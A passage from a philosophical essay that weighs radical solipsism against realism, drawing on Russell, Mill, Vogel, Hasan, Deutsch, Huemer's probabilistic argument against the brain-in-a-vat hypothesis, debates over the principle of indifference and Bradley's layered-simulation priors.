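The rules about movement and digestion work the same way on Sunday as on any other day, because they do not refer to me. The rule about seeing covers dogs and pennies as well.

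A solipsist who uses only laws of experience cannot refer to the cat, its stomach or its whereabouts at noon. The list has to run more like this:

1. After an experience as of the cat on the rug, the next experience as of the cat will be as of certain places and not others, depending on how much time seems to have passed and whether I seem to have shut the door.
2. If I seem to feed the cat, and a clock later seems to show that ten hours have passed, any experience as of the cat will include mewing.
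3. If my experiences as of the cat continue without a break, each will closely resemble the one before.
4. After a dreamless sleep, clocks will seem to have moved on by an amount that matches the cat's hunger, the coldness of the kettle and the length of the candle.

The last item is necessary because a radical solipsist has no stream of experience during dreamless sleep. On this view, the eight hours of sleep never occur, yet afterwards every clock, kettle and candle appears as if they had passed.

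One evening the cat is silent at six, and at seven I find a torn food packet behind the sofa. The realist adds one event, that the cat tore open the packet at noon, and the existing rules then account for both the silence and the packet. The solipsist needs a new law connecting the cat's silence with my finding the packet an hour later. The solipsist would need another law if the cat had caught a mouse instead, or if a neighbour had fed it through the window, and there is no limit to the number of such unobserved events that could happen.

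Such laws also explain little. In *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, Jonathan Vogel (1993) holds that an explanation is ad hoc if what does the explaining is too close to what needs explaining. If the two are the same, then on his view one has simply accepted a brute fact. Vogel made this point against philosophers who reject sceptical hypotheses merely for being sceptical, but it also applies to a solipsist who explains this evening's silence and packet by a law that silence and packets go together.

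The solipsist can reply that the realist's fourth rule is more complicated than it looks. Schwitzgebel points out that a realist's psychology needs complicated, overlapping and competing brain mechanisms to work out the shape and orientation of a penny from the light that reaches the eye. For the penny in one's hand, a law that links the feel of turning it directly to its changing look might be simpler. But the realist uses the same eye and brain to explain seeing the penny, the cat and the candle, and so adds this complication only once. The solipsist can also state the rules of perspective once, as a general law of how things look, but has no general law about what happens between one look and the next, because on this view nothing happens then.

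### Mill's permanent possibilities

John Stuart Mill had found a way to fill those gaps, which he presented in *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, a chapter of his 1865 book on the Scottish philosopher Sir William Hamilton. His theory is a form of phenomenalism, the view that a statement about a physical object is really a statement about the experiences people have or would have.

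Mill sees a piece of white paper on a table and goes into another room. He no longer has the sensations the paper gave him, but he believes that he will have them again if he goes back, and that he would have had them if he had gone back at any moment in between. He calls these possibilities of sensation "conditional certainties". They come in groups, so when he sees the paper he knows what he would feel if he touched it. They are also permanent, unlike the sensations themselves. Mill defines matter as a "Permanent Possibility of Sensation" and says he believes in matter only in this sense. He believes that Calcutta would still exist if everyone there suddenly died, and by this he means that anyone taken to the banks of the Hooghly would still have the usual sensations.

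Mill also explained why people think they believe in something more. Once the possibilities have their own name, people come to regard them as a different kind of thing from sensations. He appealed to parsimony here, arguing that if known habits of mind would produce the belief in an external world anyway, we need not assume people are born with it. This argument is about where the belief comes from, and leaves open whether matter exists in the sense that Mill rejected.

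Mill's theory gives the solipsist a much better account of the cat. I have no experience of it between one o'clock and six, but if I had looked at any moment, I would have seen it somewhere in the room, and it would have seemed hungrier as the afternoon wore on. The cat does not spring into being at six, because I could have seen it throughout the afternoon. The solipsist can now account for the torn packet too. If I had looked in at noon, I would have seemed to see the cat tearing it open, and this possible experience takes the place of the realist's unobserved event.

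This creates a difficulty for the solipsist. Mill admitted that we seldom find one actual sensation regularly following another. He thought the regular sequences in nature nearly always hold between groups of possibilities. For example, the fire goes out while we sleep, which ends a possibility of warmth, and the corn ripens while we are away, which creates a possibility of food. So Mill, the most careful defender of doing without matter, and Russell agree that actual experiences, taken alone, follow few good laws.

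But a radical solipsist believes only in actual experiences, not in sensations that nobody has, and so must explain what makes it true that I would have seen the cat at noon. The realist can say that the cat was there. The solipsist could say that it follows from the laws of experience, but laws that hold between actual experiences are too few and patchy to settle it. The only alternative is to accept it as a brute fact, along with a similar one for every moment and every spot where I might have stood.

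The realist has brute facts too, such as the basic laws of physics. But if the cat was on the windowsill at noon, I can use the rules of perspective to work out what I would have seen from the doorway, the armchair or the top of a ladder. The solipsist can do the same calculation, but only by putting a position for the cat into it and then denying that a cat was there.

Mill was not a solipsist. He held that other people share his possibilities of sensation, though not his sensations, and that this "puts the final seal" on our belief in an external world. A solipsist who adopts Mill's account has to leave out this claim about other people.

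### Why a ball looks round from every side

So far the rival account has needed either many special laws or a large stock of brute possibilities. Some sceptical hypotheses avoid both by copying the realist's causes one for one. In *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990), Vogel imagines a computer with a file for every object the realist believes in. If the realist thinks wind blew a paper off a desk, the sceptic says a wind file activated a paper file. Carter, in *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*, notes that Vogel gives up Russell's kind of argument at this point. The two accounts have the same number of causes, related in the same way, so neither is structurally simpler.

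Vogel looks instead at what the causes are. Suppose there seems to be a hyacinth beside my door. The realist says it has a location. The sceptic says its file has a pseudo-location, perhaps a set of coordinates written on a disk. Two physical objects cannot be in the same place at the same time, which Vogel thinks is a necessary truth. Nothing similar prevents two files from containing the same coordinates. The sceptic must therefore add a rule against this or fail to explain why no two things ever seem to be in one place. Either way, the realist has the better explanation.

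The same is true of shape. A ball has a circular outline from every direction because it is a sphere. A file representing the ball is a magnetic pattern, which doesn't imply a circular outline, so the programmer has to add an instruction to produce one.

In *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, Hasan (2018) develops the argument using projection, the outline you get by tracing a scene on a windowpane with one eye closed. Geometry alone determines a shape's outline from any given viewpoint. Three lines that meet in a Y might be the corner of a box, or three separate sticks that happen to line up from where I am standing. If I step to one side and they still meet, the corner is the better explanation, and each further view can support it or count against it. The same geometry explains why, from a train, nearby bushes rush past while a barn on the horizon hardly moves. Hasan's realist explains all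 these views by one relation, projection, whereas in the computer version a separate connection between files may have to produce each view.

Carter doubts that Vogel's truth about location is necessary. Vogel's argument needs something we could know without studying the world, but it took twentieth-century physics to discover that particles such as electrons cannot occupy the same place, while bosons can. Hasan has a similar worry, and regards the triangle inequality, the rule that one side of a triangle is always shorter than the other two together, as a better example.

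But a sceptic who replaces the computer with a demon can explain this necessity too. If the demon imagines a space in full detail, the triangles in it also obey the inequality. According to Hasan, Kevin McCain replied on Vogel's behalf in 2014 that the sceptic must still add that the demon carries out this plan and keeps to it. Hasan finds this reply inadequate as it stands, because the realist must also assume that real space has and keeps a certain arrangement. Hasan's own answer is that the demon needs an idea for each object, part and process in the realist's world, and also a lasting intention to deceive me. Without the intention, the sceptic can't explain why I experience only my surroundings when the demon is also thinking of distant galaxies and the insides of atoms. The realist can say that only things that affect my sense organs affect what I experience.

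Radical solipsists posit neither a demon nor a computer, so they have no demon's intention to explain and no computer files to keep apart. But they do have to explain why an apparent ball looks round from every side while an apparent coin usually looks oval. They could adopt the single law that visual experiences follow one another as projections of solid shapes would. This law is as general as Hasan's and describes the same views, but it is a law about how things would look if there were solid shapes.

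### Having a shape and looking that shape

In the argument about the ball, Vogel moves from the ball being round to the ball looking round. Gifford (2013), in *Skepticism and elegance*, objects that there is an explanatory gap between having a property and appearing to have it, and that Vogel's strategy fails once we account for this gap. A round ball cannot be seen in a dark cellar, and behind a curved lens it may look egg-shaped. To get from the ball to the experience, the realist needs light, an eye, a brain and a psychophysical law specifying which experiences accompany which physical states, and none of this follows from geometry. The realist does without a rule about shapes, but may need just as many rules to explain appearances.

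Gifford also argued that if Vogel's strategy did work, it would remove doubts that people ought to have. McCain replied in 2016 that Gifford was wrong on both counts and that realism remains the better explanation of our experiences. According to McAllister (2026), in *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification*, McCain holds more generally that the best explanation of how things appear is that they are that way. In the dispute with the computer sceptic, McCain's side can give Gifford a good answer. The sceptic also needs a rule that leads from files to experiences, because nothing about a magnetic pattern makes it look like a ball. Since both sides need a rule of this kind, the need gives neither an advantage unless one rule is more complicated than the other.

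This answer does not work against a radical solipsist, who links one experience directly to another and so never has to get from matter to experience. Realists need psychophysical laws that this opponent does not, and nobody has yet written those laws down, so we cannot tell how much complexity they add. Realists can still reply that the same laws would serve for every object and every occasion, whereas the solipsist needs special laws for a growing number of incidents.

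### Whether experience can be the starting point

All these arguments treat experience as evidence, which we can describe first and explain afterwards. The philosopher Ernest Sosa doubts that anyone can do this, and Carter agrees with him. They object that a description of experience that assumes nothing about an external world contains too little to support an inference to one, and that adding enough to support the inference means assuming an external world.

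Russell says that his cat appears in one part of the room and later in another. But if I am not entitled to assume that there is a room, all I have is a tabby patch next to a rug-like patch, and later a tabby patch next to a bright rectangle. Sosa adds that I may not rely on other people's testimony either, or on memory beyond what reason and introspection can support, which leaves little from which to establish any correlation. Carter makes a similar point about Vogel. Even to say that objects never appear to overlap, one must know what an object is and what it would be for two of them to be in one place, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn this from sense-data alone.

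The objection is serious for someone who hopes to build up knowledge of the world from experience alone. It matters less in a dispute with a solipsist, who also needs memory and concepts to state laws of experience. If tabby patches are too little evidence for a cat, they are also too little for the law that links feeding to mewing. Where a concept came from is also a separate question from what the evidence supports. An astronomer may have got the idea of an ellipse from a dinner plate and still have good evidence that a planet's orbit is one. Hasan tries to describe the evidence in terms of lines, corners and changing sizes in the visual field, without mentioning objects, but he assumes that experience has spatial content of this sort.

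Sosa also asks what the argument is for. If it describes how people ordinarily know that there is a hand in front of them, it is implausible, because hardly anyone has worked it out. If it describes only a justification they could have had, they are like someone who guesses a theorem that happens to have a proof. McAllister makes a related objection to McCain, that a person with good grounds for a belief is justified in holding it only if they believe it because of those grounds.

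Russell partly anticipated this. He said that our belief in an external world doesn't originally come from argument but is instinctive. The argument shows that the belief fits with our others and helps to systematise them, so there is no good reason to give it up. This is a weaker claim than that simplicity proves there is an external world. Russell admitted that the argument was "less strong than we could wish", and according to Carter he moved to a very different view of perception soon afterwards. Carter's own view is close to Russell's earlier one. He thinks that perceptual knowledge doesn't rest on inference, but that inference to the best explanation can improve it by showing us that our senses are reliable.

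It is also not obvious why the simpler explanation should be true. James Beebe's *The abductivist reply to skepticism* (2009) argues that most attempts to answer scepticism by explanatory virtues run into fatal objections. He thinks the ones that rely on a priori justification, which does not come from experience, can avoid them. A general sceptic can question whether simplicity is a guide to truth, but a solipsist who rejects the external world because Ockham's principle favours a smaller theory cannot, having already relied on simplicity.

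### The dream-rock

Several of these arguments lead to the conclusion that a solipsist can match the realist's predictions only by calculating what would happen in the realist's world. Deutsch argues that such a solipsist has gained nothing.

Deutsch starts from the trial of Galileo in 1633. The Inquisition let people use the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun to make predictions, but not to describe what was really the case. Deutsch constructs what he calls the Inquisition's theory, in which the Earth stands still and the planets move in complicated loops, so that from the Earth they look exactly as they would if they and the Earth were going round the Sun. No observation from the Earth can count against this theory. But if someone asks why a planet turned back on a certain date, the only answer is that this is how it would look if the Sun-centred theory were true. One has to understand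 the Sun-centred theory first and then deny it. The Inquisition's theory was supposed to avoid the complication of a moving Earth, but all its explanations refer to one.

Deutsch thinks solipsism has the same defect. A solipsist's dream contains people who argue against solipsism, sometimes with arguments the solipsist had not thought of. If "I" means only the thoughts and feelings I am aware of, these people are something other than me. If "I" includes my unconscious mind, I have an "outer region" that is vastly larger and more varied than the conscious part and follows the laws in the dream's physics textbooks. Studying this region with telescopes would count as introspection. When Samuel Johnson kicked a rock to refute the idealist George Berkeley, his foot rebounded, and any explanation of that must include a complicated account of the rock. A solipsist would call it a dream-rock, but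 otherwise the solipsist's account and the realist's "could share the same script". Deutsch concludes that solipsism is "realism disguised and weighed down by additional unnecessary assumptions".

This is most effective against the wide solipsist. If an unconscious part of my mind keeps track of the cat, it needs items that correspond to the cat's position, its stomach and the torn packet. My mind then contains as many items as the realist's house. This is similar to how Hasan counts the demon's ideas. Wide solipsists can still say that all these items are of one kind, since all are mental. But nobody feels them, I can't control them, and they behave just as physical things would. If calling them "mental" adds nothing to this description, the wide solipsist differs from the realist only in vocabulary.

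If it does add something, for instance that everything will cease when I die, the wide solipsist needs a further law that the rules for the cat's movement and digestion stop applying at my death. The rules themselves don't refer to my lifespan, so a realist who applies them gets a cat that outlives me. Nothing I ever experience could support the further law, and law simplicity counts against it. It could still be true, so even here Deutsch has given a reason to reject the view without showing that it contradicts itself.

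The radical solipsist can reject an earlier step, Deutsch's assumption that if I meet an argument I had not thought of, something must have thought of it. On the solipsist's view, an experience as of hearing an argument occurred, and nothing lies behind it. Deutsch's definition of "I" shows that dream-people would be distinct from me if they existed, but not that they exist.

The radical solipsist still needs laws. Laws that link only actual experiences are patchy, as Mill admitted and the torn packet illustrates. The only general law available is that my experiences go as they would if there were a world of such and such a kind. To apply it to the cat, I have to work out where a cat would have been at noon and what it would have eaten. This calculation uses everything in the realist's account, and the solipsist then adds that none of it exists.

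Deutsch is therefore right that the radical solipsist gains no simplicity in laws. But the solipsist can still claim entity simplicity, because one can use a calculation without believing in the things it refers to. Navigators, for example, find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere centred on the Earth, without believing that the sphere exists.

But navigators can explain why the pretence works: the stars are so far away that their different distances don't affect the result. Deutsch gives a similar reason for not believing in the people in a mirror. They look as complex as real people, but we know how mirrors work, and the complexity comes from the people in front of the glass. When we wake from a nightmare, we can stop believing in its monsters because our own minds seem enough to explain them. The radical solipsist has no comparable explanation of waking life. On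 this view there is no mirror, and not even an unconscious mind to make up the story, so it is a brute fact that experience fits, in every detail anyone has checked, a description of things that don't exist. Someone who cares only about the number of entities can accept this without contradiction, but cannot also claim simpler laws than the realist's.

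## Weighing solipsism with prior probabilities and likelihoods

The radical solipsist has to accept as a brute fact that experience runs as if there were cats, kettles and candles. This looks like an enormous coincidence, and Bayes' theorem lets us ask how improbable it is. *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories* (Huemer 2016) uses the theorem to argue that one is probably not a brain in a vat. The argument was not aimed at solipsism, but we can ask how much of it also applies to it.

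### A vat that could produce anything

Sceptics point out that scientists could give a brain in a vat any experience whatever, so no experience can rule out the vat hypothesis. Huemer thinks this flexibility is what is wrong with the hypothesis, because if it fits every possible course of experience equally well, it makes none of them probable.

On the broad version of the hypothesis, I am a brain in a vat and a scientist's computer causes my experiences, but we assume nothing more about what they are like. Suppose that every sequence of experiences the computer could produce is equally probable. To illustrate, Huemer had a program randomly colour each point of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid from about 16.7 million colours. All 200 images he made looked like static on an untuned television. He is sure that someone could watch such images for a lifetime without seeing one that looked like anything.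 Almost all possible sequences of experience are similarly disordered, so an orderly life would be extremely improbable on these assumptions.

A sceptic may object that scientists choose what their brains experience, and would be unlikely to choose static. Huemer agrees that it is better to consider the possible scientists than the possible experiences, but thinks our experiences are improbable on the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis either way. The scientists might want to give the brain pleasure, or the sensation of purple, or a simulation that is funny or morally improving. A realistic, rather bland life in the early twenty-first century is an odd choice among so many. Their equipment would also have to run without noticeable delays or breakdowns, and their vast program without visible bugs. Huemer gives no figure, but he thinks very few of the possible scientists would meet all these conditions.

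A fair comparison requires both sides to explain the same thing. The exact details of my life, down to the yellow tablecloth in front of me, are improbable on realism too, since a being with reliable senses could have had very different experiences, such as those of an octopus. Huemer therefore considers only general features of experience, such as how easily we can interpret it as experience of lasting objects.

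Realism alone does not guarantee orderly experiences. Properties might be scattered at random through space and time, and an accurate view of such a world would look like static. So the realist has to add that the world contains lasting objects that obey laws. Huemer thinks this is fair because the sceptic also needs lasting objects, namely the brain, the vat and the computer. With this assumption, the realist can expect orderly experiences, because the realist thinks that we perceive those objects. The sceptic still can't, because a perfectly stable computer can produce static.

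### Building the order in

The sceptic can respond by making the hypothesis narrower: I am a brain in a vat, and the computer gives me coherent experiences. This makes coherent experience certain, so the likelihood is 1. However, the narrow hypothesis consists of the broad one plus a further claim, and the rules of probability determine its prior:

P(broad and coherent) = P(broad) × P(coherent given broad)

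Suppose that the broad hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 100, and that a vat would produce coherent experiences one time in a billion. The narrow hypothesis then has a prior of 1 in 100 billion. Its likelihood is a billion times higher than that of the broad hypothesis, but its prior is a billion times lower, so the sceptic gains nothing. Huemer compares this to pushing a bump around under a rug. The same is true if the sceptic instead specifies that the scientists are brilliant programmers who like to simulate ordinary lives.

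Realists can also add to their hypothesis that experience is coherent. This lowers its prior much less than it lowers the vat hypothesis's, because coherent experience is much more probable if we perceive lasting objects. Huemer admits that he has very little idea what the prior probability of realism is. He needs only the weaker claim that the vat hypothesis does not have a vastly higher prior, and he supports it by pointing out that the two hypotheses are about equally simple and general.

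Huemer finds the same fault in a rival to Newton's theory of gravity, on which God wills the planets to move along the paths we observe. God could have willed any other paths, or these paths until New Year's Day and different ones afterwards. Newton's theory allows far fewer motions, so observing one of them supports it much more strongly. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves was also shocking, but Huemer counts it as a serious theory because it could explain only a limited range of appearances. He would take a strange account of our experience seriously too if it could explain only experiences roughly like ours.

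### From the vat to the solipsist

The bare claim that only my stream of experience exists is as uninformative as the broad vat hypothesis, because it is compatible with a lifetime of static, a single endless note, or nothing but an itch.

A small example shows how much this might matter. Suppose my whole experience is of a 10-by-10 grid of squares, each either black or white. There are 2^100 possible images, or about 1.27 × 10^30. I see a solid black rectangle on a white background. There are 55 ways to choose a run of neighbouring columns and 55 ways to choose a run of neighbouring rows, so 55 × 55 = 3,025 of the images show a single rectangle.

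If nothing lies behind the images and all of them are equally probable, the probability of seeing a rectangle is 3,025 in 2^100, or about 1 in 4 × 10^26. A display that showed a billion random images every second would take about 13 billion years, on average, to show one. If instead a rectangular block stands behind the display and casts its shadow on it, seeing a rectangle is certain. After seeing one, even someone who had thought the block a million times less probable than nothing being there would have to think it about 4 × 10^20 times more probable.

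But this comparison is unfair in the way Huemer warned against. The realist has assumed that there is a solid block behind the display. If the realist had assumed only that there is some matter there, each of the hundred places behind the squares could have been full or empty, and only 3,025 of the 2^100 arrangements would cast a rectangular shadow. To expect a rectangle, the realist needs the general assumption that matter comes in solid blocks. The solipsist should therefore be allowed a general assumption too, such as a law of experience that the black squares always form a rectangle. Both sides can then be certain of seeing a rectangle, and both give each particular rectangle a probability of 1 in 3,025, so seeing one no longer favours either side.

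All the difference must then lie in the priors. If the solipsist's law is one of a thousand equally plausible laws, some of which might require stripes or chequerboards, it has a probability of 1 in 1,000 given solipsism. If matter could equally well have been arranged in a thousand general ways, the realist's assumption also has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A vat sceptic has to make one assumption about the matter in the computer and another about the images it produces, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in a million. Huemer's argument is so effective against the vat because of this double assumption. The radical solipsist posits no computer, so has to assume order only once.

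The display is too simple to show the solipsist's main difficulty, which is accounting for what happens between experiences. Suppose a black bar one column wide moves one column to the right every second, returning to the left when it reaches the edge. Sometimes the display goes dark, and a clock beside it shows for how long. A realist who believes that the bar keeps moving in the dark can work out where it will reappear. A solipsist whose law links each image only to the image one second later cannot, and must give each of the ten columns a probability of 1 in 10. If the bar reappears where the realist predicts after each of 20 dark spells, the realist's likelihood is 10^20 times the solipsist's.

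The solipsist can fix this by adding that after *n* dark seconds the bar reappears *n* columns further on. This rule is no more complicated than the realist's account. To cover a whole life, however, the solipsist needs the general law that experience goes as if there were a world. With this "as-if" law, the solipsist's predictions always match the realist's, so no experience can favour either view.

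Huemer's formula still applies to the as-if law. Its prior is the probability of solipsism multiplied by the probability that, if solipsism is true, experience mimics a world. Experience could follow simple laws without mimicking a world, as it would if it were an endlessly rising musical scale or a kaleidoscope. The solipsist has to divide probability among such streams, but a realist who believes that we perceive lasting objects does not. This seems to be a disadvantage for solipsism. But nobody knows how many kinds of orderly stream there are or how plausible each is, so we have no reason to think that the disadvantage is anything like 1 in 10^26. The realist's hypothesis also includes psychophysical laws, which solipsists will say lower its prior.

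Littlejohn (2014), in *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism*, objects that most of the order in my experience lies in the past, so I know it only through memory. Scientists could have created a brain a moment ago and given it false memories of an orderly life. If I say that seeing my hand once can't justify believing in it, because I might be deceived, I can hardly say that seeming to remember an experience justifies believing that I had it.

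This objection is open to the drastic solipsist, who accepts only the present moment, but not to a solipsist who relies on memory to establish laws of experience. The display suggests a partial answer, since a single image was enough to distinguish a rectangle from static. My present visual field, with its edges, surfaces and shading, is also far from random. The drastic solipsist therefore has something to explain, though much less than a lifetime's experience would give them.

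### Which possibilities should count equally

The example gave very different results depending on whether we treated all images or all laws as equally probable. Both assumptions rely on the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle is compelling in simple cases. If only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed a murder, it would be odd to be confident, without further evidence, that it was the gardener.

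But we can often divide up the same possibilities in several ways. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* discusses a standard example in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If all lengths are equally probable, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre is 1/2. If all volumes are equally probable, it is 1/8, because a cube with a 1-centimetre side has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre and the volumes range up to 8.

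In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer proposed applying the principle of indifference to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. Suppose someone drove 100 miles in one to two hours, and so at an average speed of 50 to 100 miles per hour. The probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we treat all durations alike, and 2/3 if we treat all speeds alike. Huemer's answer is 2/3, because the speed explains the duration. The proposal does not settle every case, since it isn't obvious, for instance, whether a cube's length explains its volume or the other way round.

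When Huemer's proposal is applied to the display, the result depends heavily on what laws are. Some philosophers think that a law makes events happen as they do. If laws of experience do this, they explain the images, so the solipsist should spread probability over laws and has only a modest disadvantage. Humeans think that a law only summarises what happens. Laws of experience then depend on the images, and the solipsist seems to have to spread probability over all 2^100 possible images. But a Humean realist has the same problem with the 2^100 arrangements of matter behind the display, so the solipsist is worse off only if the realist has a different view of laws.

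Spreading probability evenly over images would also make it impossible to learn from experience. Schwarz imagines 1,000 ravens, each either black or white, of which we have seen 100, all black. If every way of colouring the other 900 is equally probable, the probability that they are all black is 1 in 2^900. Similarly, if every sequence of images is equally probable, someone who has seen a thousand rectangles in a row should still expect static next. Solipsists and realists both accept induction, so neither can consistently assign probabilities this way.

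Smithson argues in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* that spreading probability over laws does not make induction safe either. Suppose a process that can produce A or B has produced A 98 times in a row. Huemer assumes that the process has some fixed chance of producing A, and that every value of this chance is equally probable at the start. The probability of another A is then 99/100. Smithson objects that the chance might have been fixed until now and drop to zero from now on. This hypothesis fits the past equally well, and if we give the two hypotheses the same prior, the probability of another A tends towards 1/2 as the run of As grows longer. Smithson concludes that the principle of indifference supports the sceptic about induction, if it supports anyone.

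Smithson is writing about induction, not solipsism, but the hypothesis that the chance drops to zero resembles the as-if law. Each is a rival built to fit all the evidence so far, so only its prior can count against it. Most people would reply that a chance that suddenly drops is more complicated than a constant one. Schwarz accordingly restricts the principle to equally simple and equally specific hypotheses, and thinks that simpler ones should generally have higher priors. He favours measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program, though he has reservations.

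Philosophers disagree about the principle of indifference. Novack defends it against apparent counterexamples in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*. Gallow (2023), in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, argues that if chances are more than patterns in events, one cannot both spread one's confidence evenly over all possibilities and match it to the chances. Huemer's argument relies on indifference, so such doubts also affect any attempt to use it against the solipsist. Huemer replies that some applications of the principle can be right even if others are wrong, and that a sceptic should have to produce a natural application on which the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis does well. Spreading probability over laws seems to be a natural application on which solipsism does fairly well.

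### Bradley's layers of deception

If two hypotheses make the same predictions, the realist's remaining hope is that realism has a higher prior because it is simpler. Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, examined how far this argument could support realism. He defined realism and scepticism so that each entails all of one's evidence, which leaves only the priors to compare. He then applied two arguments for preferring simple theories, from Huemer (2009), *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, to sceptical hypotheses.

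The bounded asymmetry argument starts from the fact that any subject has a simplest theory but no most complex one, because we can always add something. Since the theories' probabilities must add up to 1, they cannot stay the same forever as complexity increases. Letting them rise for a while before falling would arbitrarily favour, say, the third level of complexity over all the others. The natural choice is a probability that falls at every step, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

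To build such a scale, Bradley imagines layers of deception. He calls any apparent reality a "universe". At level 1 there is one universe, with no simulations. At level 2, someone in the real universe creates a simulated one. At level 3, people in that simulation create another, and so on without end. We could build the same sequence from dreams within dreams, or from a demon deceived by a greater demon. Bradley assumes for simplicity that only people in simulations are deceived, so realism is true at level 1. Because level 1 is the simplest, realism is more probable than any particular layer of deception.

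The argument shows that the probabilities should fall at each step, but not how fast, so it does not make realism more probable than all the layers put together. If the probabilities halve at each step, level 1 has a probability of 1/2, the same as all the others combined. If they fall by only a tenth at each step, level 1 has a probability of 10 per cent, level 2 has 9 per cent, and the chance that there is more than one universe is 90 per cent.

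The numerousness argument relies on there being more complex theories than simple ones, and does not assume that a complex world is less probable than a simple one. Suppose that the truth is equally likely to be parsimonious or profligate, and that there are three parsimonious theories and five profligate ones. Dividing each half equally gives each parsimonious theory a probability of 1/6 and each profligate one 1/10. Bradley's example for scepticism concerns Newton's laws. With one universe, there are two possibilities, since the laws either hold or don't. With two universes there are four, since the laws may hold in both, in neither, in only the first or in only the second. If one universe and two universes are equally probable, each of the two one-universe possibilities has a probability of 1/4 and each of the four two-universe possibilities has 1/8.

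These figures favour a detailed realist theory over an equally detailed sceptical one. But the probabilities of the four sceptical possibilities still add up to 1/2, as do those of the two realist ones, so whether there is a simulation is as open as before. Bradley concludes that both arguments support realism, but only a little, with "scepticism remaining a serious alternative". He thinks they also explain why we prefer one common cause to two separate ones, as in Reichenbach's story of shadows on the walls of a cube.

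### A scale that starts at zero

Bradley's scale starts at one universe because he is comparing realism with deceiver hypotheses, and a deceiver must exist in some universe. The scale has no obvious place for radical solipsism. The solipsist has an apparent reality, which is all Bradley's definition of a universe requires. But if we count only universes that exist independently of the person experiencing them, the solipsist has none. Huemer observed in 2009 that "one cannot posit fewer than zero entities", so zero is the natural place to start counting.

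If we start there and the probabilities again halve at each step, radical solipsism has a probability of 1/2, realism has 1/4, and a world with one layer of simulation has 1/8. The argument that made realism more probable than any particular deception now makes solipsism twice as probable as realism.

The numerousness argument gives a less clear result. Realism has two versions, one where Newton's laws hold and one where they fail. Solipsism also has two, because apples will seem to fall either as Newton's laws require or in some other way, and the solipsist has to allow for both. Each of the four versions then has a probability of 1/4, and neither side has an advantage. Solipsism would have an advantage if it counted as a single version with a probability of 1/2, on the grounds that a solipsist believes in no universe where Newton's laws could hold or fail.

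The realist can reply by measuring complexity by laws. Huemer noted that the bounded asymmetry argument works for any measure with a lowest value and no highest, such as the number of parameters in an equation. The as-if law uses all the realist's laws, and the solipsist adds a denial that the things those laws describe exist. If that denial counts as one step, and the probabilities halve at each step, realism is twice as probable as solipsism, whereas the same argument makes solipsism twice as probable if we count universes. The result therefore depends on whether we measure simplicity by entities or by laws, and the argument gives no basis for choosing between them.

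Another reply is that the argument does not apply. Huemer restricted it to cases where the alternatives form an endless series, each adding more of the same kind of thing. For example, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who proposed Neptune, could have proposed two new planets, or three, or any larger number. Huemer thinks dualism and materialism do not belong to such a series, because they are two answers to a question about how mind and matter are related. The dispute between solipsists and realists could likewise be seen as about whether experience depends on anything else, rather than how many universes there are. If so, the solipsist loses the advantage of starting at zero, but Bradley's support for realism does not extend to this dispute either.

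Even if solipsism is very improbable, its exact probability can matter a great deal in ethics. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, by Tarsney, concerns the view that the value of a world is the average lifetime welfare of everyone in it. If there are ten billion people and I raise my own welfare by one unit, the average rises by one ten-billionth of a unit. If solipsism about minds is correct, I am the only one with any welfare, so the average rises by a whole unit. Therefore, if I give solipsism a probability of one in a billion, it contributes ten times as much to the expected average as the ordinary world does. An average utilitarian might then have to act almost as an egoist. Tarsney suggests that this may be a reason to reject average utilitarianism, but that it might also be an argument for egoism.

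### Whether a simpler theory is more likely to be true

All these calculations assume that simplicity has something to do with truth. Scientists prefer simple theories and have been very successful, which might be evidence that simple theories tend to be true. Huemer worries that this defence is circular, because we may have to rely on simplicity to conclude that successful theories are true. A solipsist also doubts that the laboratories, instruments and generations of researchers involved in these successes ever existed. The solipsist would grant only that simple laws have predicted experience well, and can use the same laws in as-if form.

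It is therefore easy to see the appeal of Beebe's demand that the justification for preferring better explanations should not come from experience. According to *The abductivist reply to skepticism*, nearly everyone who works on inference to the best explanation disagrees with him. Beebe himself thought that his proposal had a chance only if its defenders could explain how we know necessary truths about probability without relying on experience.

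McCain replied in *In Defense of the Explanationist Response to Skepticism* (2019) that Beebe had not adequately supported either of his main claims: that only an a priori justification will do, and that such a justification would require an account of a priori probability. If McCain is right, someone can reasonably prefer the realist explanation without first having a theory of probability, just as people reasoned well before anyone wrote down the rules of logic. But this does not help settle a dispute with a solipsist who denies that the realist's explanation is better, because the realist then has to give a reason without relying on facts about the physical world.

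*In Defense of Rationalism about Abductive Inference*, by Hasan, defends the kind of justification that Beebe wanted. Hasan first argues that "probable" here cannot refer to how often beliefs based on the senses are true. A demon's victim has the same evidence as we do and is equally justified in believing in tables, although nearly all such beliefs are false in the demon's world. Frequencies are even less use for deciding about solipsism, since I have only one stream of experience to go on.

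Hasan prefers the economist John Maynard Keynes's view that probability is a logical relation between propositions, somewhat like entailment but weaker. The philosopher Frank Ramsey objected that he could not perceive such relations. Hasan thinks this objection fails, and that we could not justify any non-deductive inference without some direct grasp of these relations.

Huemer has a similar argument. We can't observe probabilities directly, so we must infer any probability we learn from experience, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. But this inference is reasonable only if our observations make the conclusion probable, which is another claim about probability. To avoid an infinite regress, some claims about probability must be justified without observation.

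Solipsists who accept induction should find this argument persuasive, since their own laws of experience depend on such inferences. But it shows only that some a priori probabilities exist, not that simpler theories have higher ones. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, denies that a more parsimonious theory is more probable than its rival, other things being equal. Huemer (2009) concluded that parsimony about entities typically has no evidential value in philosophy. Bradley thinks it can have some, and Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, also defends a role for simplicity in philosophy.

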